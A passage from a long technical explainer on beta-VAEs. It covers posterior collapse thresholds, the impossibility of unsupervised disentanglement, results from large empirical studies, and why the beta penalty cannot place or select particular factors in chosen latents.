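A small increase in R improves the reconstruction at the rate (v/s) e^(−2R) and costs β. The gain is largest at the start, when R = 0 and the rate is v/s. If v/s is no more than β, even the first bit of information costs more than it brings, and the latent stays passive. If v is greater than βs, R grows until the gain falls to β, which happens at

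R = ½ ln(v / (βs))

In this example, three components have variances 9, 1 and 0.09, and s = 0.1. The table gives the information, in nats, each latent carries.

| Beta | Threshold βs | v = 9 | v = 1 | v = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.60 | 1.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.56 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising beta removes the same amount of information from each remaining component, so the weakest are lost first. Each component still encoded is reconstructed with a squared error of βs, so its reconstruction also becomes less accurate as beta rises.

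In *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, Wang and Ziyin (2022) prove the threshold for a broader class of linear models. "Posterior collapse", the usual name for latents becoming passive, is partial if some latents survive and complete if none do. Wang and Ziyin trace the collapse to the part of the KL term that penalises the posterior means, and show that the variance of the prior does not affect the threshold.

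In the example, the weakest component is lost even at β = 1, because its variance is below that of the decoder's noise and the model can account for it as noise. This agrees with *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019), which shows that collapse can occur in a linear VAE even when the encoder's posterior is exactly right. More training does not help, because once β passes the threshold in a linear model, the collapsed state is the only stable one, according to *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023).

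The variance v adds up over all the pixels that a component changes. A component that changes 300 pixels together, each with variance 0.03, has v = 9, while one that changes only 3 pixels by the same amount has v = 0.09. A small object can therefore disappear from the code however much it matters to the user. Something similar happened in the 3D game used in the transfer experiments, where the standard beta-VAE stopped reconstructing the objects that the agent had to collect.

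The same reasoning suggests why a beta chosen for images may be too high for tabular data, where a factor may affect only one or two columns. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports that beta-VAEs collapse much more severely on tabular data than on images. Its explanation is that a single column holds much more information than a small neighbourhood of pixels, so the same beta restricts the code more.

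The formula does not apply directly to dSprites. Moving a shape changes the pixels nonlinearly, so position has no single variance v, and a nonlinear encoder can use one latent to encode what a linear encoder would spread over many. But lowering beta or raising the capacity target still adds factors roughly in order of how much they improve the reconstruction.

### Why the score rises and then falls

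In 2017, Higgins and colleagues found that their disentanglement score on dSprites rose and then fell as beta increased. They describe disentangling as a balance between preserving information and restricting the code's capacity.

The linear model explains only why disentanglement falls at high beta. If the variances differ, its latents follow the principal axes at every beta, so raising beta can only remove information. The rise in disentanglement at lower beta must come from nonlinear networks, where a higher beta makes noise matter more to the choice of axes.

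Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, trained beta-VAEs with 15 latents at eight values of beta from 1 to 256, using ten seeds for each. Their datasets were dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D-real, a set of photographs of objects on a robotic arm. On all three, the MIG and SAP scores peaked at intermediate values of beta and fell at high ones, with the clearest fall on MPI3D-real.

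Low scores at high beta have been attributed to the loss of mutual information between latents and factors. Both scores measure the gap between the two most informative latents for each factor, so both must approach zero when no latent carries information about the factors. In the Gaussian case, a latent whose squared correlation with a factor is 0.96 carries 1.61 nats about it, while one with a squared correlation of 0.04 carries only 0.02. The weaker latent may still respond to that factor alone, but it scores almost the same as pure noise. A low score at high beta may therefore mean that the factors have disappeared from the code rather than become mixed.

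Vu and colleagues also prove that every β above 1 leads to total collapse in their linear model. This result differs from the threshold above because their decoder learns its noise level. For the component with v = 1, if β = 4 and s = 0.1, the best encoder leaves a squared error of βs, or 0.4. The decoder then raises its noise variance from 0.1 to 0.4 to match that error. This moves the threshold to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, above the component's variance, and the latent becomes passive. With β = 1, the error already equals the noise variance, so the noise variance and the threshold stay the same.

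This runaway process requires a separate noise level for each direction in the data. Wang and Ziyin use a decoder with one noise level for all directions, and they find that collapse can occur or be absent whether or not the decoder learns that level. Vu and colleagues' deep networks had no noise variance to learn because their decoders output pixel probabilities. Their scores declined gradually and were often best with a beta above 1. The theorem therefore illustrates how information can vanish, but it does not predict which beta will give the best scores.

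The λβ-VAE, a proposed fix for this collapse, adds a second penalty on reconstruction error, equal to λ times the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. This penalty does not weaken as the learned noise grows, so it always favors transmitting some information. For a single component, the collapsed state becomes unstable when λ exceeds (β − 1) / 2v, which is 1.5 for β = 4 and v = 1. In simulations with five factors and 100-dimensional data, the scores fell to nearly zero for every β above 1 without the extra penalty, but with it they did not, even at β = 32.

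For the image datasets, Vu and colleagues trained ordinary beta-VAEs for 150,000 steps, then for 50,000 more with the extra penalty. At high beta, this improved reconstruction and reduced the drop in MIG and SAP on all three datasets. Part of the benefit may come from a weaker KL penalty late in training, because if a Gaussian decoder has a fixed noise variance s, adding λ has the same effect as dividing beta by 1 + 2λs. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that preserving information does not by itself align the latents with the true factors.

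### A preference for simple features

Whether a latent isolates a factor depends on more than the size of the factor's effect on the pixels. Some factors do not fit well into one latent. Rotation, for example, needs two latents if the code stores it as a cosine and a sine. These latents depend on each other, because their squares always add up to the same number. A penalty on total correlation therefore discourages this code, even though it represents rotation well.

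Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025), in *Disentangling Granularity*, studied this limitation in beta-TCVAE, the variant with a separate weight on total correlation. They divide the latents into groups of equal size and penalise dependence only between groups, so latents within a group may depend on one another. With 12 latents, for example, the groups can contain 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6. They define disentangling granularity as the group size divided by the largest size allowed. Using groups of one gives beta-TCVAE, and they call the version with larger groups beta-STCVAE.

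The experiments covered more than 100,000 models trained on five datasets, with 6 to 20 latents and five network sizes. In small networks, fairly large groups gave the best ELBO. The best group size shrank as the networks grew, then increased again in the largest ones. At the same network size, a suitable group size gave a better ELBO than beta-TCVAE, except in some cases on dSprites.

Chen, Xiang and Wang conclude that models with a penalty on each individual latent tend to disentangle features of low complexity, while penalties on larger groups of latents allow more complex ones. The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. The models were compared mainly by their ELBO, and the claim about complexity rests on visual inspection of images generated in four regions of the parameter space, without a numerical measure of feature complexity. The granularity experiments also used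 beta-TCVAE and its extension. An ordinary beta-VAE penalises total correlation too, so it may well share the preference for simple features, but these experiments do not test that directly.

With a suitable group size, beta-STCVAE had a higher average MIG than beta-TCVAE, FactorVAE and the ordinary beta-VAE, although its scores varied more between runs. Its standard of separation is also looser, because a complex feature may occupy a whole group of latents, and changing one of them may alter only part of the feature.

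### Attempts to soften the trade-off

A user who cannot know the best beta in advance might let the network learn it. Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025), in *L-VAE*, do this by giving the reconstruction error and the KL term a learned weight each:

loss = (reconstruction error) / σ_0² + KL / σ_1² + σ_0² + σ_1²

The last two terms stop the network from shrinking both weights to zero. Each σ is a single number for the whole model and is unrelated to the noise in the latents. The ratio σ_0² / σ_1² acts as beta. For a given reconstruction error and KL, the loss is smallest when this ratio equals the square root of the error divided by the KL. The learned beta therefore depends on the relative size of the two terms, and nothing in the loss measures disentanglement.

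Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues compared L-VAE with beta-VAEs at β = 2 and β = 4. They used dSprites, MPI3D, and two sets of computer-generated scenes, Falcor3D (a living room) and Isaac3D (a kitchen with a robotic arm). The table shows the better beta-VAE for each dataset.

| Dataset | Beta-VAE: beta | Error | MIG | L-VAE: learned beta | Error | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 2 | 25.04 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 21.14 | 0.30 |
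| MPI3D | 2 | 15.31 | 0.16 | 1.05 | 10.79 | 0.16 |
| Falcor3D | 4 | 105.17 | 0.07 | 2.34 | 97.97 | 0.05 |
| Isaac3D | 2 | 17.08 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 12.97 | 0.17 |

L-VAE reconstructed the images better than the beta-VAE on all four datasets, but its MIG was no higher on any of them. Its score on the FactorVAE metric was higher on every dataset except Falcor3D. The method still relied on labels, because Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues chose the batch size and training length for every model using the disentanglement score of Higgins and colleagues, which requires known factors.

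In the same experiments on MPI3D and Isaac3D, beta values below 1 sometimes gave better disentanglement than higher values. The peak of the inverted U can therefore lie below 1, the setting for an ordinary VAE. However, these beta values are not directly comparable with those from 2017, because these models used squared error as their reconstruction loss, and the scale of that loss changes the effect of a given beta.

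In *Denoising Multi-β VAE*, Uppal, Takida and colleagues (2025) train one VAE across a range of β values instead of choosing a single one. The encoder and decoder both receive β as an extra input. In the simplest version, β runs from 0 to 1, the KL term has weight β and the reconstruction term has weight 1 − β. A value of 0.5 gives an ordinary VAE, and 0.8 corresponds to a conventional β of 4. At 0 the model is a plain autoencoder, and at 1 its code carries no information.

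They then train a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in small steps, to turn a code made at high beta into one that resembles a code made at beta = 0. A user can edit the high-beta code and still decode a sharp image. On CelebA, the system scored 0.378 on a measure of how well single latents capture labelled attributes, compared with 0.088 for a beta-VAE and 0.305 for the best rival. Its images were also much more realistic. Their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, was 17.9, compared with 99.8 for the beta-VAE.

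The gain in disentanglement was smaller on datasets with known factors. The MIG on 3D Shapes was 0.42, compared with 0.41 for both FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE, and FactorVAE did slightly better on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars. It is also unclear what aligns the latents in this model. Its encoder adds the same amount of noise to every latent, so the unequal noise described in the previous section cannot be the cause.

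The diffusion model can produce sharper images without restoring the factors that the high-beta code lost. It receives only that code, so it fills in what is missing with plausible details learned from other images. Uppal and colleagues observe that images decoded from low-beta codes stay closer to the originals, because those codes retain more information. If a high beta has removed a person's earrings from the code, the diffusion model can draw a convincing pair, but it has no information about what the real ones looked like.

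## Why data alone cannot identify the factors, and what 12,000 trained models showed

Even if a beta-VAE's code keeps every factor, it may store them along the wrong axes, and the images alone may not determine which axes are right. For example, rotating Gaussian factors can give new factors that are also independent and Gaussian. Locatello and colleagues proved that any independent factors with continuous distributions can be mixed into new independent factors with the same distribution. This holds even for uniform factors, whose distribution a plain rotation would change. They then trained more than 12,000 models to see how reliably disentangling works in practice.

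### The impossibility theorem

Let z = (z_1, …, z_d) be a list of two or more independent factors with joint density p(z) = Π_i p(z_i). According to the theorem, infinitely many one-to-one functions f map the set of possible factor values onto itself and meet both of these conditions:

∂f_i(u) / ∂u_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u

P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u

The first condition means that a small change in any of the old factors changes every new one, so the two sets are completely entangled. The second means that the new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so they are also independent.

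To construct such a function, Locatello and colleagues turn each factor into a Gaussian, rotate, and turn the result back. Take two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, and start from the point (0.9, 0.5):

1. Replace each value with the number below which that share of a standard Gaussian lies. Ninety per cent lies below 1.28 and half lies below 0, so the point becomes (1.28, 0).
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). The point is now (0.91, 0.91).
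3. Reverse the first step. About 82 per cent of a standard Gaussian lies below 0.91, so the new factors are (0.82, 0.82).

Changing either old factor changes both new ones. Lowering the first from 0.9 to 0.6 gives new factors of (0.57, 0.57), while raising the second from 0.5 to 0.7 instead gives (0.70, 0.90). Over the whole dataset, the new factors are still independent and uniform, because the first step turns the evenly filled square into a round Gaussian cloud, the rotation leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged, and the last step turns the cloud back into an evenly filled square.

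For any number of factors and any continuous distributions, the function is

f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u))))

Here g turns each factor into its rank between 0 and 1, h turns ranks into Gaussian values, and A is a rotation or reflection matrix with no zero entries. The proof uses a family of reflections with one adjustable parameter, which gives infinitely many choices of A.

A decoder for the new factors can apply the inverse of f and then draw the image as before. The two models generate the same images with the same probabilities, so a method that learns only from images cannot determine which model produced the data, however many images it is trained on. Any code it learns that is disentangled with respect to one set of factors is entangled with respect to the other.

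The factors in dSprites take discrete values, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but a simpler argument applies. All 1,024 combinations of horizontal and vertical position are equally common, so any reshuffling of them defines two new "positions" that are also independent and uniform.

### Earlier results on independent components

The idea that data alone cannot identify the factors comes from research on independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that when the mixing is linear, non-Gaussian sources can be identified from the data, but a rotation of Gaussian sources cannot be detected.

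That remedy fails when the mixing is nonlinear. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; full version 1999) showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions unless one limits the possible mixing functions.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains that for any two random variables x_1 and x_2, some function of both is independent of x_1. Suppose the brightnesses of two pixels follow standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8. Then (x_2 − 0.8x_1) / 0.6 is also a standard Gaussian, and it is independent of x_1. If independence were the only requirement, the brightness of a single pixel would qualify as a factor, which the paper calls absurd.

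Locatello and colleagues say that their theorem may not surprise readers who know this work. They add an explicit way to construct codes that are completely entangled with each other under the usual definition of disentanglement.

### When structure in the data is enough

The theorem shows that, for arbitrary generative models, an entangled set of factors can explain the data as well as a disentangled one. It does not show that a particular method is equally likely to learn either. Locatello and colleagues write that disentangling may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. For that to work, the method must be biased toward some solutions over others, and those solutions must match the true factors of the data.

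In the worked example, suppose the old factors are the horizontal and vertical positions of a square. Small steps right and up change the pixels in orthogonal ways. At the point (0.9, 0.5), small changes in the two new factors move the square along slanted lines that cross at about 47 degrees, so their effects on the pixels are not orthogonal. A VAE with a diagonal posterior would need more precision to produce equally good images from the new factors, so training would tend to favor the old ones.

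Several theorems state conditions under which such structure is enough. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian and that the map from factors to images is a local isometry:

JᵀJ = I

where J is the Jacobian of that map. A small step of a given length then changes the image by the same distance, whichever factors it involves. This is stricter than orthogonality, although the condition only has to hold after a suitable rescaling of each factor.

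Under these assumptions, running two older algorithms in succession recovers the factors as the number of images grows. The first, Hessian eigenmaps, applies PCA to each image and its nearest neighbours, then joins the local results into one set of coordinates. These coordinates are a linear transformation of the factors, which the second algorithm, linear ICA, can undo because the factors are non-Gaussian.

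Horan and colleagues tested this on eight sets of 3,000 realistic images from an image generator. Two properties varied in each set, such as a cat's pose and the colour of its fur. The combined method found the factors in all eight sets, while standard autoencoders, including ordinary VAEs, did no better than PCA. On one set of cats, the average correlation between latents and factors was 0.97 for the combined method and 0.39 for one of the autoencoders. Horan and colleagues did not tune the autoencoders exhaustively. The images were also much simpler in structure than ordinary photographs, because only two factors varied and they were sampled evenly and independently.

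Exact isometry is a demanding condition. Even dSprites violates it, because its shapes vary in size. Nelson, Fumero, Locatello and colleagues therefore allow some distortion in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026).

Nelson and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of success. A code is *statistically* identifiable if every training run produces the same code, apart from some simple transformation. It is *structurally* identifiable if that code also matches the true factors. Suppose the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two runs that learn the same reconstructions then have the same code up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most a constant times

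√(2L + L²)

This is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so the guarantee weakens quickly as distortion increases. Linear ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation. To show that the result matches the true factors, Nelson and colleagues also have to assume perfect reconstruction, independent non-Gaussian factors, and a nearly isometric map from the factors to the images.

As a simple alternative to the beta-VAE, the theory suggests training a plain autoencoder and applying linear ICA to its code. Nelson and colleagues compared the two methods on four image datasets, scoring them on modularity (one factor per latent), explicitness (no information lost) and compactness (one latent per factor).

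| Average over four datasets | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The ICA step greatly improved the modularity of the plain autoencoder, which then scored slightly higher than the beta-VAE on two of the three measures. On MPI3D, the one dataset of real photographs, the beta-VAE did better on all three. Nelson and colleagues took the beta-VAE's scores from an earlier study and used labels to select models, so the comparison is between the methods at their best.

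Weaker assumptions may leave the axes undetermined. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) considers a VAE-like model of binary data, such as black-and-white pixels. The model has a learned prior, and its decoder computes each pixel's probability from a weighted sum of the latents. As the number of pixels grows, the data determine the decoder more precisely, but only up to a rotation of the latent space.

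Penalising the entries of the decoder's Jacobian can also resolve the rotation, by favouring latents that each affect only a few pixels. In earlier experiments, this helped VAEs settle on particular axes, and *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) offers a theoretical justification. The paper's guarantees apply to groups of latents, so several latents may still share the factors within a group.

Simon and colleagues give another reason to require that every combination of factor values be possible. Without this requirement, a model that used the observed numbers as its latents would meet the orthogonality condition. It could fit any dataset by attributing all the structure to dependence between the latents. They argue that altitude and temperature, for example, are separate factors even though they are correlated, because a heated room can exist at high altitude.

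These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because each excludes some of the models the theorem allows. But they exclude them by making assumptions about the true factors. A user can measure whether a trained decoder is nearly orthogonal or isometric, but cannot check without labels whether the factors of interest have that property.

### Method, penalty and random seed

The theorem is about what unlimited data could determine. To see what training finds in practice, Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: beta-VAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, their name for Burgess and colleagues' method with a rising capacity target. They trained each method on seven datasets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. For beta-VAE, the strengths were β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16. All models had ten latents and the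 same convolutional architecture.

Four of the datasets were dSprites and three variants of it, with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shapes. The others were 3D Shapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that they computed more than 150,000 disentanglement scores.

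Averaged over datasets and metrics, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. On Cars3D, a model with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often beat one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

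These averages cover large differences between datasets. The table gives the shares for the MIG.

| Dataset | Explained by method | Explained by method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 26% | 72% | 28% |
| dSprites, coloured | 26% | 76% | 24% |
| dSprites, noisy | 11% | 29% | 71% |
| dSprites, *The Scream* | 45% | 66% | 34% |
| 3D Shapes | 20% | 59% | 41% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 59% | 41% |
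| SmallNORB | 71% | 88% | 12% |

On dSprites, the strength of the penalty mattered more than the method, while on SmallNORB the method mattered most. A share of variance doesn't show how large the differences in score are. If nearly all models score the same, the seed can account for most of the variance even though the differences matter little in practice.

Simon and colleagues also found large differences between runs in their 2026 comparison of posteriors, which followed the same procedure with ten seeds. On dSprites, the MIG averaged 0.11 for the beta-VAE, 0.16 for FactorVAE and 0.18 for beta-TCVAE, each with a standard deviation of about 0.07. On 3D Shapes, the averages ranged from 0.23 to 0.30 and the standard deviations from 0.13 to 0.24. The two later methods did better on average, but comparing single runs could easily have reversed the ranking.

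Locatello and colleagues fixed the six strengths in advance so that the results would not influence their choice, and they acknowledge that some methods might have done better with other values. They did not vary the architecture, the number of latents, the optimiser or the batch size. Their batches of 64 images were much smaller than the 2,048 that Chen and colleagues used in the original work on beta-TCVAE, although Chen and colleagues had found that small batches made little difference.

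The study's datasets are mostly synthetic images with a few independent factors, and each factor's values are equally common. These conditions suit methods that look for independent factors, so the study gives little reason to expect more consistent results on ordinary photographs, where factors are often correlated.

### Choosing a model without labels

Differences between runs would matter less if users could identify the good ones without labels, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to do so. No penalty strength was consistently best for any method. They also tested whether reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO or the total correlation could predict disentanglement. Some correlated with some disentanglement scores, but not consistently enough to guide selection.

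They then tested whether settings that work well on a labelled dataset also work elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew a dataset, a metric and a seed at random and found the method and strength with the highest score. They then compared an already trained model with the same settings to a randomly chosen model. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* after adding MPI3D and a seventh metric, for a total of more than 14,000 models. The table shows how often the selected settings did at least as well as the random choice.

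| Conditions of the comparison | Original study | 2020 extension |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, same metric | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same dataset, different metric | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different dataset, same metric | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different dataset, different metric | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Two random choices would win equally often, so the baseline is about 50 per cent. The top row shows that good settings exist and that labels can help find them. Most of the advantage disappears when the settings are transferred to a different dataset, as they would have to be for a user who has no labels for their own data. The main exception was the transfer from dSprites to its coloured version, which differs only in the colour of the shapes.

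Duan, Matthey and colleagues, a group that included several of the beta-VAE's inventors, responded in 2019 with Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, the method later used to select models in the macaque study. The 2020 commentary calls it a promising direction but still describes unsupervised model selection as an open problem. In the terms of Nelson and colleagues, the ranking measures statistical identifiability, so it would also rank an entangled code highly if training produced that code every time.

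### How far the scores agree

The choice of metric affects which model looks best. In the original study, five of the six metrics, all but Modularity, ranked models similarly on dSprites and on its coloured and *Scream* versions, but agreed less on the other datasets. Agreement was closest between Higgins and colleagues' metric and Kim and Mnih's, which both fix one factor at a time, and between MIG and DCI Disentanglement. DCI Disentanglement trains decision trees to predict the factors and is high when each latent is important for only one factor.

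Even metrics that usually agree can score individual models very differently. The 2020 extension shows traversals from a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on 3D Shapes, that look about equally disentangled. The FactorVAE has the higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33), but the DIP-VAE-I has the higher DCI Disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.77). MIG penalises a factor that is spread over several latents, while DCI Disentanglement penalises a latent that mixes several factors.

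The ranking of models also depends on how a metric measures the link between latents and factors. It often changed when Locatello and colleagues replaced mutual information with the importance weights of decision trees and kept the rest of the metric the same. They recommend calculating DCI Disentanglement both ways. They also found that scores based on 10,000 labelled examples were stable, but scores based on 100 were much less so, which makes disentanglement difficult even to measure with few labels.

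### Independent samples, correlated means

A stronger penalty generally made the latents less correlated in codes sampled from the posterior, as intended, but usually more correlated in the posterior means, which most people use as the code. The clearest exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises covariance between the means directly. Locatello and colleagues measured correlation by fitting a Gaussian to the codes of 10,000 images and calculating its total correlation.

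Noise can account for part of the difference. Suppose two latents each have a variance of 1 over the dataset, half of it from noise, and their means have a correlation of 0.8. The noise is independent between latents, so the correlation between the sampled codes is only 0.4. The total correlation is 0.51 nats for the means and 0.09 for the samples. An encoder can therefore reduce the penalty by adding noise, without separating the information in the means.

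This does not explain why the means become *more* correlated. Passive latents may be partly responsible. Their means hardly vary, but total correlation doesn't depend on scale, so tiny variations that two latents share raise it as much as large ones would. A high total correlation in the means therefore doesn't prove that the active latents have mixed their factors.

### Learning later tasks from fewer examples

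One argument for disentangling was that it could let a system learn new tasks from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the factors from each model's code, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled images. They defined a code's efficiency as the accuracy with 100 examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. On 3D Shapes, classifiers based on decision trees showed some benefit, but this did not extend to all datasets.

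The efficiency ratio, accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000, can rank a worse code higher. A code that gives 30 per cent accuracy with 100 examples and 33 per cent with 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.91, while one that improves from 60 to 90 per cent has only 0.67, although it is more accurate at both sizes. Some AnnealedVAE models looked efficient for this reason. Accuracy itself rose with most disentanglement scores on the dSprites datasets, and to some extent on 3D Shapes. But several of the scores may partly measure how much information the code contains, and more information would improve accuracy whether or not the factors were separate.

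Locatello and colleagues also question whether disentanglement explains earlier successes with beta-VAEs, including the transfer experiments in reinforcement learning. They caution that their own negative result might not hold for models that disentangle more reliably. Their 2020 extension cites two later studies of tasks that depend more directly on how a code arranges its information. One found that disentangled codes reduced the number of examples needed for abstract visual reasoning. The other found that they could limit the influence of an unobserved sensitive attribute on a prediction.

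## Why the penalty cannot target a chosen subset of factors

The impossibility theorem and the results from the 12,000 models are about learning any code that separates the true factors, but some users need a specific one. Someone who edits portraits may need a latent for glasses, and software that reads glasses from latent 1 needs them encoded there after every training run. Targeting means fixing such choices before training, and the term has three senses.

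Placement is the choice of which latent holds a factor. Selection is the choice of which factors get their own latents. Exclusion is a guarantee that a factor is absent from all the other latents, so changing them never affects it. A model can provide one of these without another. For example, if latent 1 adds glasses, but latent 5 also adds them as it makes a face older, the user has placement without exclusion.

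The argument that beta cannot target factors has five premises:

1. The loss contains pixels, means and variances, and no term that names a factor. This follows from the formula.
2. Reordering the latents or flipping their signs leaves the loss unchanged. This is proved.
3. What a latent isolates depends on how much each property varies in the data and on how the reconstruction term measures error. This is proved for linear models and supported by experiments on deep ones.
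4. One beta sets one threshold, so changing it adds or removes factors in a fixed order. This is exact only in the linear model.
5. Without labels, nobody can check that the model has isolated the wanted factor. This is a matter of logic for a named factor, and an experimental finding for disentanglement in general.

### A loss that names no factor

For one image, the loss depends on the probabilities the decoder gives to the pixels, on the means μ_j and standard deviations σ_j, and on beta. Suppose one user wants a latent for glasses and another wants one for the angle of the head. If they train on the same images with the same architecture, beta and random seed, they get the same model, because the two calculations are identical. Their aims can affect the result only through their choice of images, architecture, beta and seed.

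The diagonal posterior aligns latents with factors, but it treats all latents alike and does not refer to any property of the images. Rolínek and colleagues conclude that likelihood-based methods with a rotationally symmetric prior cannot be said to be designed for disentanglement. Higgins and colleagues similarly say that their own model's latents are not guaranteed to align with factors that people find intuitive, although they found such alignment to be very common.

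### Billions of equivalent arrangements

We can swap latents 1 and 7 in a trained model by swapping the encoder weights that produce them and the decoder weights that multiply them. The reconstructions stay the same, and so does the KL term, which adds the same values in a different order. We can also flip the sign of a latent by negating its mean and the decoder weights that multiply it. The KL term also stays the same here because it depends on the mean only through μ².

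Wei and Sun (2026) prove in *PDGMM-VAE* that reordering the latents leaves the objective unchanged whenever all latents have the same prior and the networks can compensate for the new order, as ordinary networks can. The reconstruction term and the KL term each stay the same, so the result holds for every beta.

Ten latents therefore have 10! × 2^10 equivalent arrangements, or about 3.7 billion. If only five of the ten are active, many of these arrangements look identical, because exchanging two passive latents has no visible effect. That leaves 30,240 ways to assign the five active latents to positions, or 967,680 counting their signs.

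The assignment of factors to latents depends on the random numbers used in training. The initial weights usually come from the same distribution for every latent, so each latent is equally likely to encode a given factor. If exactly one of 32 latents encodes glasses, the probability that it is latent 1 is 1 in 32, whatever the value of beta. Reusing the seed reproduces the assignment, but the user learns it only after the first run, and changing the data or the architecture may alter it.

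In the model that Higgins and colleagues trained on dSprites, latent 6 encoded horizontal position, latent 2 vertical position, latent 1 scale, and latents 5 and 7 rotation. Schreiber, Berry and Ahmed (2026) write in *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* that a feature found in latent 3 after one run may be in latent 5 after another, which makes experiments difficult to compare.

The latents can be ranked by importance after training, but the ranking does not identify which latent encodes a particular factor, such as glasses. Zietlow and colleagues rank them by average noise, from least to most. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* reports that the lengths of the decoder's columns give the same kind of ranking in a linear VAE.

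Schreiber and colleagues build the ranking into the training of ODIN, an autoencoder without a KL penalty. ODIN reconstructs each input from the first latent alone, then from the first two, and so on. The loss is the sum of these reconstruction errors plus a penalty on correlated latents. If the data has three perpendicular components with variances 9, 1 and 0.09, storing them in that order gives errors of 1.09, 0.09 and 0, a total of 1.18. Swapping the first two gives errors of 9.09, 0.09 and 0, a total of 9.18. The loss is therefore lower when the highest-variance component is stored first.

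For linear networks, Schreiber and colleagues prove that the best solution is the principal components in order of variance, with only their signs undetermined. They tested this on 10,000 points from a stretched three-dimensional Gaussian cloud. ODIN found nearly the same latents in every run, while the first latent of an ordinary linear autoencoder matched the first principal component reasonably well in only two of seven runs.

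ODIN fixes the order of the latents without labels. But it orders them by importance, so glasses would be in latent 1 only if they were the most important source of variation. The method also does not transfer easily to VAEs. When Schreiber and colleagues combined ordered decoding with a VAE's penalty, the latents lost much of the orthogonality that each method produces on its own.

### Why the possible selections are nested

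In a linear model, the latents follow the principal components at every beta. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) confirms this in an experiment with a linear factor-analysis model. Beta changes how many components remain in the code.

As the previous sections explained, a component survives only if its variance v is greater than βs, where s is the variance of the decoder's noise, so a rising beta removes the weakest first. Suppose there are K factors, each corresponding to one component, and no two have the same variance. The code can then contain no factors, the strongest one, the strongest two, and so on, up to all K. That makes K + 1 possible sets out of the 2^K that a user might want:

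| Factors | Sets a user might want | Sets that some beta can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

A factor can be alone in the code only if it has higher variance than every other factor. Factors with equal variance are kept or dropped together, which further reduces the number of sets of factors the code can contain.

Wang and Ziyin show that a linear model with too few latents also drops the weakest components, so reducing the number of latents leads to the same nested sets. Unlike a shortage of latents, a high beta also makes the surviving components less accurate.

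Training might still get stuck with a different set, for example if a latent happened to find a weak component first. In the linear model, it does not stay there. The analysis in *Don't Blame the ELBO!* considers a latent that holds a component of variance v_a while the code omits a component of variance v_b, and nudges the latent slightly towards the omitted one. The nudge grows or shrinks according to the sign of

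v_b / v_a − 1

If the latent holds the component with variance 1 and the code omits the one with variance 9, the result is 8, so the latent drifts towards the stronger component. If the latent holds the component with variance 9 and the code omits the one with variance 1, the result is −0.89, so the latent returns to where it was. This analysis assumes β = 1, but the conclusion also holds for higher β because, with fixed decoder noise, raising β is equivalent to multiplying that noise by β.

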